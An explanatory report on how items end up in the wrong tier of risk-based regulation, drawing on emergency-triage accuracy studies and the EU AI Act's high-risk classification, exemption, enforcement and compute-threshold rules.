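# Misclassification in Risk-Tiering Schemes: How It Happens and How It Is Corrected

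## How risk tiers work and how a classification can be wrong

A risk tier is a category that determines which rules apply to an item. Governments and companies set up tiering schemes when they have more products, AI models or activities to oversee than they can examine closely. They sort the items by expected danger, attach the strictest duties to the top tiers and leave the bottom ones largely alone. Examples include the European Union's AI Act, the safety levels that AI developers set for their own models, medical device classes, and government export control lists for sensitive technology. An item in the wrong tier gets the wrong rules, and one placed too low can stay in use for years without the tests its real danger calls for.

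The main argument for risk tiers is that inspectors are scarce. *The Hampton Review* (2005), a UK Treasury report on inspection and enforcement, counted 2.4 million business premises that national regulators could inspect and at least 600,000 inspections a year. It argued that regulators should not spend those visits on businesses whose work is inherently safe or whose managers control the hazards well. In *When risk-based regulation aims low*, the law professors Black and Baldwin (2012) describe how this approach spread through environmental, financial, food and legal regulation. Few sites are dangerous, so most end up in the lower tiers. Black and Baldwin write that, in practice, "low risk" means "low priority". The label records how much attention the agency plans to give a site, which may not match the danger the site poses to others.

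### What a scheme has to settle

Someone has to choose the unit that gets a tier. Black and Baldwin give the example of farmers who wash out their milking parlours and let a little effluent into a river. Each farm is low-risk when scored separately, but the activity poses a very large risk when scored across thousands of farms. With AI, the unit could be the product, the model inside it or a customer's use of it, and these may belong in different tiers. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) points out that a model that looks low-risk in isolation may produce high-risk outcomes once someone builds it into a larger decision process.

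Textbooks define risk as the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, but nobody can observe that quantity for a new device or a new model. Schemes therefore assign tiers using criteria that people can check, such as whether a use appears on a list. Some use a proxy threshold, a cutoff on a measurable quantity that stands in for a risk that is hard to measure. The best-known example in AI is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Others use a rule-out test, an evaluation with which a developer tries to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability and so belongs in a lower tier. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that no major AI framework has yet specified "acceptable risk" in measurable terms, which would mean that these criteria approximate a standard nobody has written down.

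Legislators usually define the tiers and leave others to assign items to them. Under the AI Act, according to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), the EU legislator and the European Commission assess risk in the abstract and define the levels, but for part of the high-risk tier the provider or deployer of a system must assess the concrete case. Self-classification means that the maker of an item decides its tier without prior approval from an authority. It is cheap and quick, and the maker often knows the item best. However, the maker also saves money if the tier is low. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) traces this incentive through the AI Act.

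Regulators also have interests that can bias classification, as Black and Baldwin describe. Divisions inside an agency "bid up" their risks to win staff. An agency may label only as many sites "high" as it has the staff to handle. Where fees rise with the tier, the agency's need for income can push firms into higher tiers. Moving classification from the maker to the regulator therefore changes the bias but may not remove it.

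The last choice is when to review a classification. A classification is a judgment made at one point in time, and Black and Baldwin suggest assessing how stable it will be until the next review. They also separate sites that are inherently low-risk from sites that are low-risk only because good management is controlling a serious hazard. If the managers at the second kind of site leave or grow complacent, the site can become dangerous, and its tier wrong, without any visible change in what it does. Moving an item, or a whole category of items, to another tier after the first classification is called re-tiering. It raises the awkward question of how to treat legacy items, which a company had already sold or released when their tier changed.

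### False lows and false highs

An item is a false low if it is in a lower tier than the scheme's own criteria or purpose would warrant, and a false high if it is in a higher one. The maker of a false high pays for unnecessary tests and paperwork, so it has good reason to protest. The maker of a false low has no such reason, and the people at risk from the item usually do not know that it was classified.

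Some disagreements about an item's tier involve no error. A boundary case is an item that reasonable classifiers, applying the same rules, could place on either side of the line between two tiers. A scheme with many boundary cases has vague rules. This is a fault in the scheme and isn't evidence that anyone classified badly.

False lows come about in different ways, and it matters which, because the remedies have little in common.

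The simplest kind of error is a misapplied rule. The criteria are sound, but the person using them gets the answer wrong, through ignorance or self-interest. This is easy to do under the AI Act. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical analyses found the Act's classification logic complex enough to require specialised expertise, yet practitioners have to apply it. The study built a web-based tool to observe them doing so. A second reader who knows the rules can correct this kind of error by reviewing the file.

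A proxy that misses the risk is harder to catch, because everyone may have followed the rules. The farm that counts as harmless on a site-by-site score has been tiered according to the rules, but its tier is wrong given the scheme's purpose. Firms can also game proxies. *Red Teaming AI Policy* describes "benchmark shopping", in which a developer picks the evaluations least likely to show that its model has the capabilities that trigger stricter duties. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* adds that firms can get under a threshold by splitting a high-risk system into parts or renaming it, while the harm stays much the same. To fix a faulty proxy, the authority has to change the criterion rather than reread the file, and that may re-tier hundreds of items at once.

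A correct tier can become wrong if the item's abilities, use or surroundings change after classification. Black and Baldwin mention a factory that alters its production process, and a waste site that normally moves waste through quickly but where it begins to pile up. Such changes are easy to make in software, and customers reconfigure and repurpose AI systems all the time. Because the tier was correct when it was assigned, only a later review can catch the problem.

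### Why nobody knows how many false lows there are

Suppose that a scheme covers 1,000 systems, of which 250 are truly high-risk, and that classifiers are right 90% of the time in both groups. That is a generous assumption for rules that practitioners find hard. The result looks like this:

| | Placed in the high tier | Placed in the low tier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 225 | 25 | 250 |
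| Truly low-risk | 75 | 675 | 750 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The high tier holds 75 false highs, a quarter of its contents. Assessors examine every system there and the makers complain, so many of the 75 will be discovered. The low tier holds 25 false lows among 700 systems. How large that error seems depends on the denominator, since the 25 are 10% of the truly high-risk systems, 3.6% of the low tier and 2.5% of all systems. A regulator could make the scheme look better by quoting only the last figure, which is accurate.

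Now let the regulator audit the low tier by drawing 35 systems at random, one in twenty. On average the sample will contain 1.25 false lows. The chance that it contains none is

(675/700) × (674/699) × … × (641/666) ≈ 0.27.

So the audit would miss all 25 dangerous systems in the tier about 27% of the time. A clean result doesn't rule out an even larger number. If the tier had 56 false lows, more than double the true number, a sample of 35 would still miss them all about one time in twenty. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 25, the regulator would need to examine 78 systems, and that could still leave the other 24 undetected.

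This calculation overstates the audit's accuracy because it assumes that auditors never make mistakes. If they too are right 90% of the time, then in a sample of 35 they will, on average, flag one false low and three or four harmless systems, so most of their flags will be mistaken. Auditors also have to judge the danger itself. If they only reapply the scheme's criteria, they will find misapplied rules but miss the systems that were rated too low because of a bad proxy.

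Few regulators run even this audit, because tiers are meant to reduce the number of inspections at low-risk firms. *The Hampton Review* reported, with approval, that targeted intervention was replacing the large-scale random inspections of the past. Targeting is sensible for an agency short of inspectors, but it removes the random inspections of supposedly safe firms that would let the agency estimate its rate of false lows. Black and Baldwin found that scoring at the low end has to be "broad brush" because close analysis of minor risks is hard to justify, and that heavy monitoring of those risks is hard to justify too. They cite a 2007 figure that Britain's Health and Safety Executive inspected a firm on average once every 14.5 years.

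Regulators therefore tend to learn about their low tiers from outside sources. Black and Baldwin surveyed officials at the four environment agencies of the UK and Ireland. Respondents thought their agencies were generally good at identifying changes in risk, but many said such changes were very hard to spot and often surfaced through complaints. Senior policy staff were less satisfied than field officers. Sometimes a court draws attention to a low-risk area. According to LSE, where Black and Baldwin worked, the European Court of Justice found in 2009 that Ireland had breached its duty to inspect septic tanks, a typical low-risk item for an environment agency.

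Random checks can still help, although paying for enough of them is difficult. Several US states let low-risk sites certify themselves under an Environmental Results Program, backed by targeted and random inspections, and Black and Baldwin report that the combination improved compliance.

### Emergency triage, where the errors can be measured

Hospital emergency departments use a tier scheme in which classifications can often be checked within hours. In more than 70% of US emergency departments, a triage nurse uses the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) to assign each arriving patient a level, from I for the most critically ill to V for the least. The nurse decides quickly, using vital signs and judgment. Staff then examine and treat patients at every level, and the records show who needed a ventilator. Regulators rarely get a similar check on the cases they place in their lowest tiers.

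Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, used such records to grade nurses' decisions in 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 Kaiser Permanente emergency departments in Northern California between 2016 and 2020. Five emergency physicians and three nurses first ranked treatments by how critical an illness they imply. A level 1 intervention is a life-saving measure within an hour of arrival, such as invasive ventilation or admission to intensive care. Level 2 covers the same measures later in the visit and a further group of critical drugs. Levels 3 and 4 are less critical. The team combined this ranking with a count of the types of resource each patient used, such as laboratory tests or a CT scan, to define error for each ESI level. When clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the algorithm's classifications, their judgments matched the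 algorithm's 96% of the time.

| Level the nurse assigned | Undertriage (false low) if the patient had | Overtriage (false high) if the patient had |
|---|---|---|
| I | not possible | fewer than two resources and no level 1 or 2 intervention |
| II | a level 1 intervention | fewer than two resources |
| III | a level 1 or 2 intervention | fewer than two resources |
| IV | more than one type of resource, any level 1–4 intervention, or a hospital admission | no resources |
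| V | any resource, any level 1–4 intervention, or a hospital admission | not possible |

By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. Severe illness is rare, so nurses can undertriage a large share of severely ill patients and those cases will still be a small share of all visits. Of the patients who went on to need a level 1 or 2 intervention, nurses had put only 65.9% in levels I and II, which is the index's sensitivity for severe illness. They had put the other third or so in the middle and lower levels, including stroke patients at level IV who needed clot-dissolving drugs.

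The errors were also uneven. Undertriage rates varied threefold between hospitals that used the same index, and after adjustment Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients. The uniform 90% accuracy in the worked example is more optimistic than what happens in practice.

Because the triage levels are judged in hindsight, a patient who worsened unexpectedly after triage can count as a nurse's error, even though the level may have been right when it was assigned. The records cannot fully separate such changes after classification from misjudgments. Sax and colleagues suspect that about two-thirds of the undertriaged cases mattered less clinically. Their figures apply only to version 4 of the index, which a fifth version replaced in 2023.

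Later studies find fewer missed patients, largely because they define severe illness differently. Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, pooled 27 studies with 510,777 patients. They put sensitivity at 81.8% when severe illness meant death soon after triage and 81.5% when it meant admission to intensive care, so triage still missed roughly one critical patient in five. Sensitivity in individual studies ranged from 46% to 100%, and Wandl and colleagues note that medicine has no generally accepted reference standard for urgency. Even when the outcomes are known, the rate of false lows depends on a decision about what should have counted as high.

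In the newest measurement, *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, Nguyen (2026) analysed 418,025 stays at one Boston hospital from 2011 to 2019. Nurses using the Emergency Severity Index (ESI) had missed 12.4% of the patients who died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours, placing them in levels III to V. They missed a smaller share of critical cases among adults aged 80 and over (11.1%) than among those under 65 (14.0%), but the older group had more misses per 100 stays (1.42 against 0.55) because critical illness is much more common in old age. Patients aged 80 and over also had about twice the risk of younger adults at the same ESI level. The index does not weight its decision points for age, so it appears to be a proxy that misses part of the risk even when the nurse applies it correctly.

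A scheme can produce fewer false lows if it is allowed to produce more false highs. *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit* tested a Swedish prediction model on Norwegian trauma records, where undertriage (false lows) was 56.0% and overtriage (false highs) was 30.6%. One setting of the model would have cut undertriage to 5.0% and raised overtriage to 61.0%. A milder setting gave 16.8% and 35.0%, which many people would prefer. Trauma medicine does have a recommended ceiling for undertriage, 5%, but *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department* found a rate of 34.4% at a hospital in Kraków among severely injured patients aged 65 and over, many of whom had head injuries but were still fully conscious and seemed well.

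Besides adding work, cautious classification can make a tier less useful for setting priorities. The ESI handbook advises level II for children who are a danger to themselves or others. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of behavioural health visits by Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026), nurses gave that level to 83.5% of the children. Using criteria from the handbook's fifth edition, Hoffmann and colleagues classed 57% of visits as overtriaged and 8% as undertriaged. These rates are close to the 58.5% and 7.4% that *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024) reported for about a million children's visits of all kinds. When most patients are in one tier, staff can no longer use it to decide whom to see first, and they fall back on personal judgment.

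The harm from a false low depends on what happens next. In the same Californian cohort, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026), in *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, found that undertriaged patients with severe illness waited about 8 minutes longer for care than correctly triaged ones. Delays were longer for some conditions. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, followed 5,929 patients with one of three dangerous diagnoses and found that nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them. Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta spent 64 minutes longer in the department before transfer or admission. Undertriage did not delay care for patients with a major heart attack, although nurses had put 16% of them in the middle tier. All 21 departments had a protocol for rapid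 electrocardiograms, and staff typically ordered one within five minutes of arrival whether or not the triage level was right.

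## The EU AI Act's high-risk list and the exemption providers grant themselves

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, places strict duties on "high-risk" AI systems, requires the companies behind some others to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and leaves the rest largely alone. General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate tier. A system's provider, the company that builds it and puts it on the market, makes the first decision about its tier. A low tier can save the provider a lot of money. *Risky Business or Safe Bets*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's study of German start-ups, cites a 2021 estimate that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product.

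A provider can wrongly place its system below the high-risk tier either by concluding that the system is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses or by accepting that it is on the list and then exempting it. The Act requires a provider that claims the exemption to record its reasons and register the system, but it places neither duty on a provider that believes its system is off the list.

### AI inside regulated products

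Under Article 6, an AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. The first depends on existing product law. In the 2024 wording, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page reproduces, the system must be a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws must require an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale. AI for robot-assisted surgery is a typical case, and some medical software also qualifies this way.

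The meaning of "safety component" decides many of these cases, and legislators changed it in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, attributes the change to the old definition's lack of clarity, which risked putting systems in the high-risk tier without justification (a false high, in this report's terms). A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that serve only non-safety aspects of convenience, performance or quality control do not count.

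That exclusion does not apply if a system's failure would endanger health and safety. Such a system is a safety component even if the provider sells it as a convenience. Reviewers at the appliedAI Institute could not classify a platform that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries to improve their safety, performance and lifespan, because the answer depended on where customers used it. Under the new wording, the provider has to consider what would happen if a prediction were wrong.

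The same regulation reduced the range of products to which the Act applies directly. A product that needs independent assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference, no longer meets the test. AI in machinery keeps its high-risk label, but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

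### The list of uses

The other route is Annex III, which names eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas qualifies as high-risk only if it has one of the specific uses that the annex lists there. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers. The list is exhaustive, so a harmful use that nobody thought to include stays in a lower tier until someone amends the annex.

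Article 6 gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May and took comments until 23 June. It appears not to have published a final version by early December. Even a final version would not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

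In the draft's examples, software that rates the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, while software that rates companies from their balance sheets is not. If a company's owner personally backs a loan to the company, the European Commission would leave a credit check on that owner outside the list, because the company is the main beneficiary. Similar software assessing the same person's finances could therefore fall in either tier, depending on who receives the money. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering also falls outside the law-enforcement area, because it is meeting its own legal duty, not acting for the police.

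The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, for critical infrastructure, the draft covers only systems that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. It excludes systems that merely inform staff or optimise performance, and those used only for cybersecurity. One of the appliedAI Institute's borderline cases is software that predicts when machines need maintenance, which its researchers thought might be low-risk in factories but high-risk for wind turbines. Under the draft, the turbine software might not be high-risk either if it only makes maintenance cheaper.

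Whether a system falls on the high-risk list depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The provider therefore writes much of the evidence that determines the system's tier. Misuse does not count towards the intended purpose, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

The European Commission's draft tries to stop providers from exploiting this definition. If a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Banning a use in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. This reading could put many general-purpose assistants in the high-risk tier unless their providers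 credibly restrict them. Authorities would also have to judge tone and emphasis across many documents, which is likely to produce borderline cases.

The appliedAI Institute doubts that every system has one intended purpose. Many of the start-ups it studied sell to several sectors, and a tool that analyses documents could be high-risk in a human resources department and low-risk in a marketing department. Similarly, a shift-planning tool may be low-risk if it predicts how many customers will come, but it could easily become high-risk if it takes account of employees' characteristics.

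### Four conditions for an exemption

Under Article 6(3), a provider can keep a system on the Annex III list out of the high-risk tier if the system poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. The exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk through the product route. The Commission's draft gives examples of systems that would and would not qualify.

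| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful", or ranking them |
| It improves the result of a finished human activity | Flagging contradictions in completed work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
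| It prepares for an assessment | Showing a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

The condition on past decisions allows a system the most influence. The system may flag that an official's decision differs from earlier ones, and a person may then change the decision after a proper review. The European Commission wants that review to be "meaningful and comprehensive" and the system to also explain the discrepancy. The other conditions confine a system to clerical, editorial or preparatory work.

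A provider cannot take a system out of the high-risk tier just by having a human sign off each decision. Human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the list, and it helps with the exemption only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow or preparatory, or that the system merely improves finished human work. Otherwise, a provider could lower the tier of almost any decision-support tool by adding an "approve" button.

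The four conditions are a proxy for harm, and the draft treats them as close to conclusive. Providers do not have to separately assess whether the system is risky. If it meets a condition, the Commission accepts that it may be exempt even though "certain risks might remain". Providers must read the conditions narrowly and in light of the rule against material influence, which gives an authority some room to object.

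In one of the Commission's own examples, a system that spots incomplete visa forms and starts their return to the applicant could count as performing a narrow procedural task, and so be exempt from the high-risk tier. If it wrongly returned complete forms, some applicants could miss a deadline without any official having assessed their case. Judged by the Act's purpose, the system would be a false low, even though the provider had applied the condition as the Commission describes it.

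The Act also bars the exemption for any system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, reliability or likely behaviour. Software that ranks job applicants by predicted performance does this, so its provider could not exempt it by calling the ranking "preparatory". Much of Annex III concerns judgments about individuals, so many of the most consequential systems probably do not qualify for the exemption.

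The profiling rule can also cover systems whose main purpose is something else. The Commission describes a tool that checks for departures from a company's past recruitment decisions and thereby evaluates the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The tool might meet the condition on past decisions, but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters. By contrast, a customs system that scores the risk of shipments from container numbers, routes and payment methods does not profile anyone. Sorting people by age, sex or height is profiling only if the system uses those facts to predict or judge something about them.

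A provider might try to avoid these rules by dividing one system into several, each harmless on its own. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* warned of this tactic, and the Commission's draft counters it by requiring the parts to be assessed together. If their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the exemption is unavailable even for a module that would qualify alone. A clerical function can keep its exemption if it is separable and does not contribute to the decision.

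The draft is less clear about agentic AI, systems that carry out chains of actions with some independence. In one paragraph, the Commission treats linked agents as a single high-risk system when they together serve a high-risk purpose. Another paragraph could be read as denying the exemption to any component of an agentic system. The difference could matter a great deal to companies that use agents for routine filing, and the final guidelines would need to settle it.

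### What studies have found so far

Nobody can count real misclassifications under the Act yet, because the classification rules do not apply until later. The Digital Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the product route. Most of the duties on high-risk systems start on the same dates. The European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. Until enforcement begins, the evidence comes from people classifying systems as an exercise.

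The appliedAI Institute ran the largest such exercise since the Act entered into force. It used a language model with web search to collect 2,451 uses of AI from the websites and product materials of 628 German start-ups. It then had five language models, now well out of date, classify each use, and took the most common answer, or the lower tier in a tie. Two human reviewers checked the results, and the institute assigned each start-up the highest tier among its products. It could not classify 69 firms. Of the other 559, 142 (25.4%) were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties, and 270 were low-risk.

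The institute concludes that the high-risk share is well above the 5% to 15% that the Commission expected in its 2021 impact assessment. Even if none of the 69 unclassified firms were high-risk, the share would still be 22.6% of all 628 firms, and if all of them were, it would be 33.6%.

A bigger problem is that the Commission estimated a share of AI applications, while the institute counted companies, which had about four uses each on average. A company with one high-risk use and three harmless ones counts as high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk firms had only one high-risk use, such uses would make up about 6% of the 2,451 uses, which is inside the Commission's range. The true share could be much higher, but the study does not report it. Its figure is more useful as an estimate of how many start-ups will have to deal with the high-risk rules, since a company with even one high-risk product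 must do so.

The study also compared the automated tool's answers with the reviewers' final decisions:

| Reviewers' final decision | Tool chose high-risk | Tool chose transparency duties | Tool chose low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 | 142 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 | 147 |
| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 | 270 |
| Total | 197 | 142 | 220 | 559 |

The tool agreed with the reviewers on 501 of 559 firms, or 89.6%. It missed none of the 142 high-risk firms but placed 49 low-risk firms in the high-risk tier. Without human review, 35% of the firms would have counted as high-risk, more than a quarter of them wrongly. On these figures alone, the tool looks good for screening, because it misses no high-risk firms and leaves a manageable number of false alarms for people to clear.

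The zero is weaker evidence than it looks because the reviewers saw the tool's label before making their own decision, and any label they both accepted became final. If the tool rated a high-risk product as low-risk and both reviewers accepted it, the table would count that rating as correct. The reviewers changed 58 labels, lowering 57 and raising one. The tool may have erred almost entirely on the side of caution, or the reviewers may have looked harder at high-risk labels than at low ones. A test in which lawyers classified the products without seeing the tool's answer could distinguish between these explanations. The institute chose not to use stronger methods because it wanted an exploratory map.

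The accuracy figure is hard to rely on for other reasons too. The developers refined the tool's instructions when they found types of use that it usually got wrong, apparently using the same start-ups on which they later reported its accuracy. The study reports covering 2,451 uses but elsewhere says that reviewers checked "600-plus", so they may have checked only one use per firm. The reviewers worked from model-written summaries of marketing material, which often lacked the details that decide the tier. For one motion-capture product, they could not tell whether it could identify the people it filmed.

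The institute did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption because no official guidance existed at the time. The 25.4% is therefore the share before exemptions, and may include firms whose products qualify for one. The study cannot show how many providers will claim the exemption or how many will do so wrongly. The institute also expected the 2026 amendments to have little effect on its figures, on the grounds that they changed only dates. But the final regulation also narrowed the product route, so some firms may since have moved out of the high-risk tier.

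Research on human classifiers has a similar gap. *Self-Service or Not?*, the Siemens study mentioned earlier, involved 78 practitioners. It can help explain what people find difficult about the rules, but it did not measure whether they classified systems accurately. Hauer and colleagues and appliedAI published earlier classification exercises in 2023. They used drafts of the Act whose criteria differed significantly from the final text, so their results are mainly of historical interest.

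### How authorities could find a false low

A provider that claims the exemption must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market or into service, and must hand it over if a national authority asks. It must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission's original proposal for the Digital Omnibus would have dropped this registration requirement.

The argument for dropping the registration requirement is that it imposes a cost on providers whose systems are supposed to pose no significant risk. It seems odd to make them file entries in a database built for risky systems. The written assessment would still exist, and an authority could still request it.

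An authority can request an assessment only for a system it knows about. A register gives inspectors a list to sample at random. It also lets people affected by a system look it up, and having to claim an exemption publicly may discourage weak claims. Providers have to write the assessment anyway, so dropping the register entry would have saved them little.

The European Parliament and Council kept the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but deleted two entries from the form. They also kept the written assessment.

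Under Article 80, an authority with "sufficient reason" to think that a system exempted by its provider is high-risk must evaluate it against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines (activeMind.legal, *Article 80*). If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it must promptly require the provider to bring it into compliance. A provider that fails to do so faces fines (European Commission, *Article 80* summary), and the authority can take provisional measures against the system. Article 80 has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but authorities have had little to enforce because the rules on what counts as high-risk start later and the guidelines are still a draft.

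Article 80 also depends on someone having reason to suspect that a system is misclassified. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, and these reports could provide leads. But a provider that has exempted its system does not regard it as high-risk, so it has no reason to think the reporting duty applies. Wrongly exempted systems are therefore the least likely to generate reports, and authorities will have to rely on complaints, the register and their own checks.

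Article 80 also does not cover a provider that never claimed an exemption because it thought its system was not on the list. Authorities can still challenge that view through general market supervision, but they have no register of such systems and no written assessment to request. A company that wants to avoid attention may do better to describe its product's purpose vaguely than to claim an exemption openly. The draft guidelines on intended purpose are the main defence against this, so the Commission has more reason to finish them.

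The Digital Omnibus moves enforcement for some systems from national authorities to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. The AI Office will supervise most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and those embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system, act on complaints and impose fines. It can also impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day that the company fails to comply with certain orders. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will act. These powers are strong, but the AI Office still has to find the cases in which to use them.

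### When the use or the list changes

A customer can make a system high-risk by putting it to a new use. Suppose an employer buys a general tool for summarising documents and adapts it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the employer would become the system's provider and take on the duties of the high-risk tier. The original company would no longer count as the provider of that particular system.

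This sensibly puts the duty on the party that made the change, but that party may know little about the Act or the model inside the product. The Act therefore requires the original provider to cooperate by supplying technical documents, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. Authorities can now fine companies that don't. However, the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Companies will be tempted to include that sentence in every contract, and an employer that ignores it would have to meet the high-risk requirements without help.

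The list itself may also be wrong. The Commission must review Annex III every year and can add, change or remove uses by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The Parliament and Council normally have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The Commission may also add or loosen a condition of the exemption if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows this is necessary to maintain protection. Neither change may reduce the overall level of protection.

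The requirement for evidence is reasonable, but evidence that a condition is too generous would have to come from exempted systems, which get the lightest oversight. The register would also help with this if authorities use it to select systems for examination. Otherwise the Commission may hear mostly from providers who think the list is too long. The 2026 amendments to the product route already responded to worries about systems in too high a tier.

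### Systems already on the market

Even a correct reclassification may not subject older systems to the high-risk rules. Under Article 111, those rules apply to a system already on the market when they take effect only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Digital Omnibus clarifies that this protection covers every unit of the same type and model. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a hiring system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk requirements as long as the design stays the same.

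This spares companies from recertifying products they have already sold, but it also gives them a reason to release systems before the deadline and to avoid major changes later. Whether frequently updated software stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. However, providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities, and the authorities that use them, must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed. The European Commission's draft gives a later date, 31 December 2030, for AI components of the large-scale IT systems set up under the EU laws listed in Annex X, if those components were on the market before 2 August 2027.

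## The EU AI Act's compute threshold for general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can write code, translate contracts and answer medical questions, so its provider cannot foresee every product that customers build on it. The AI Act therefore classifies these models mainly by their capabilities rather than their intended purpose. Providers of all general-purpose models have some duties, such as summarising the training data. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also run safety evaluations, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

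According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model enters this top tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Comparing a new model with the most advanced ones is difficult, especially before its training is finished, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications).

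In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities. But providers can estimate it fairly easily, and they can do so before training starts because they have to reserve the computers in advance. Capability tests, which some AI companies use for their own tiers, usually need a trained model.

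### A presumption that providers can rebut

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts if the model is unfinished, and advises providers to add details of the model's size, data and training. It does not accept safeguards as a reason to leave the tier, because they reduce the risk without removing it.

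The top-tier duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the provider wins, the duties stop applying at that point, but the provider must notify the Commission again if important facts change or the evidence turns out to be misleading.

Because the legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, the Commission expects the standard for inclusion to rise over time. A model that clearly belonged in the tier in 2024 may have a good case for leaving it today, even though its capabilities haven't changed. Providers can therefore correct false highs one model at a time.

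There is no equivalent procedure for models wrongly placed in the lower tier. Under the Act, compute is only evidence of high-impact capabilities, and a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations still has them if it matches the most advanced models. But the European Commission says in its answers to common questions that it does not expect providers of models below the threshold to notify it or follow the top-tier rules unless it has designated their model. The provider of a small but very capable model therefore has little reason to check whether it belongs in the top tier.

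### Counting the operations

For many language models, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the model.

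DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful historical example. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The estimate is

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. This covers only the main training run. The Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning, but those would have had to take twice as much computation as the main run to push the model over the line.

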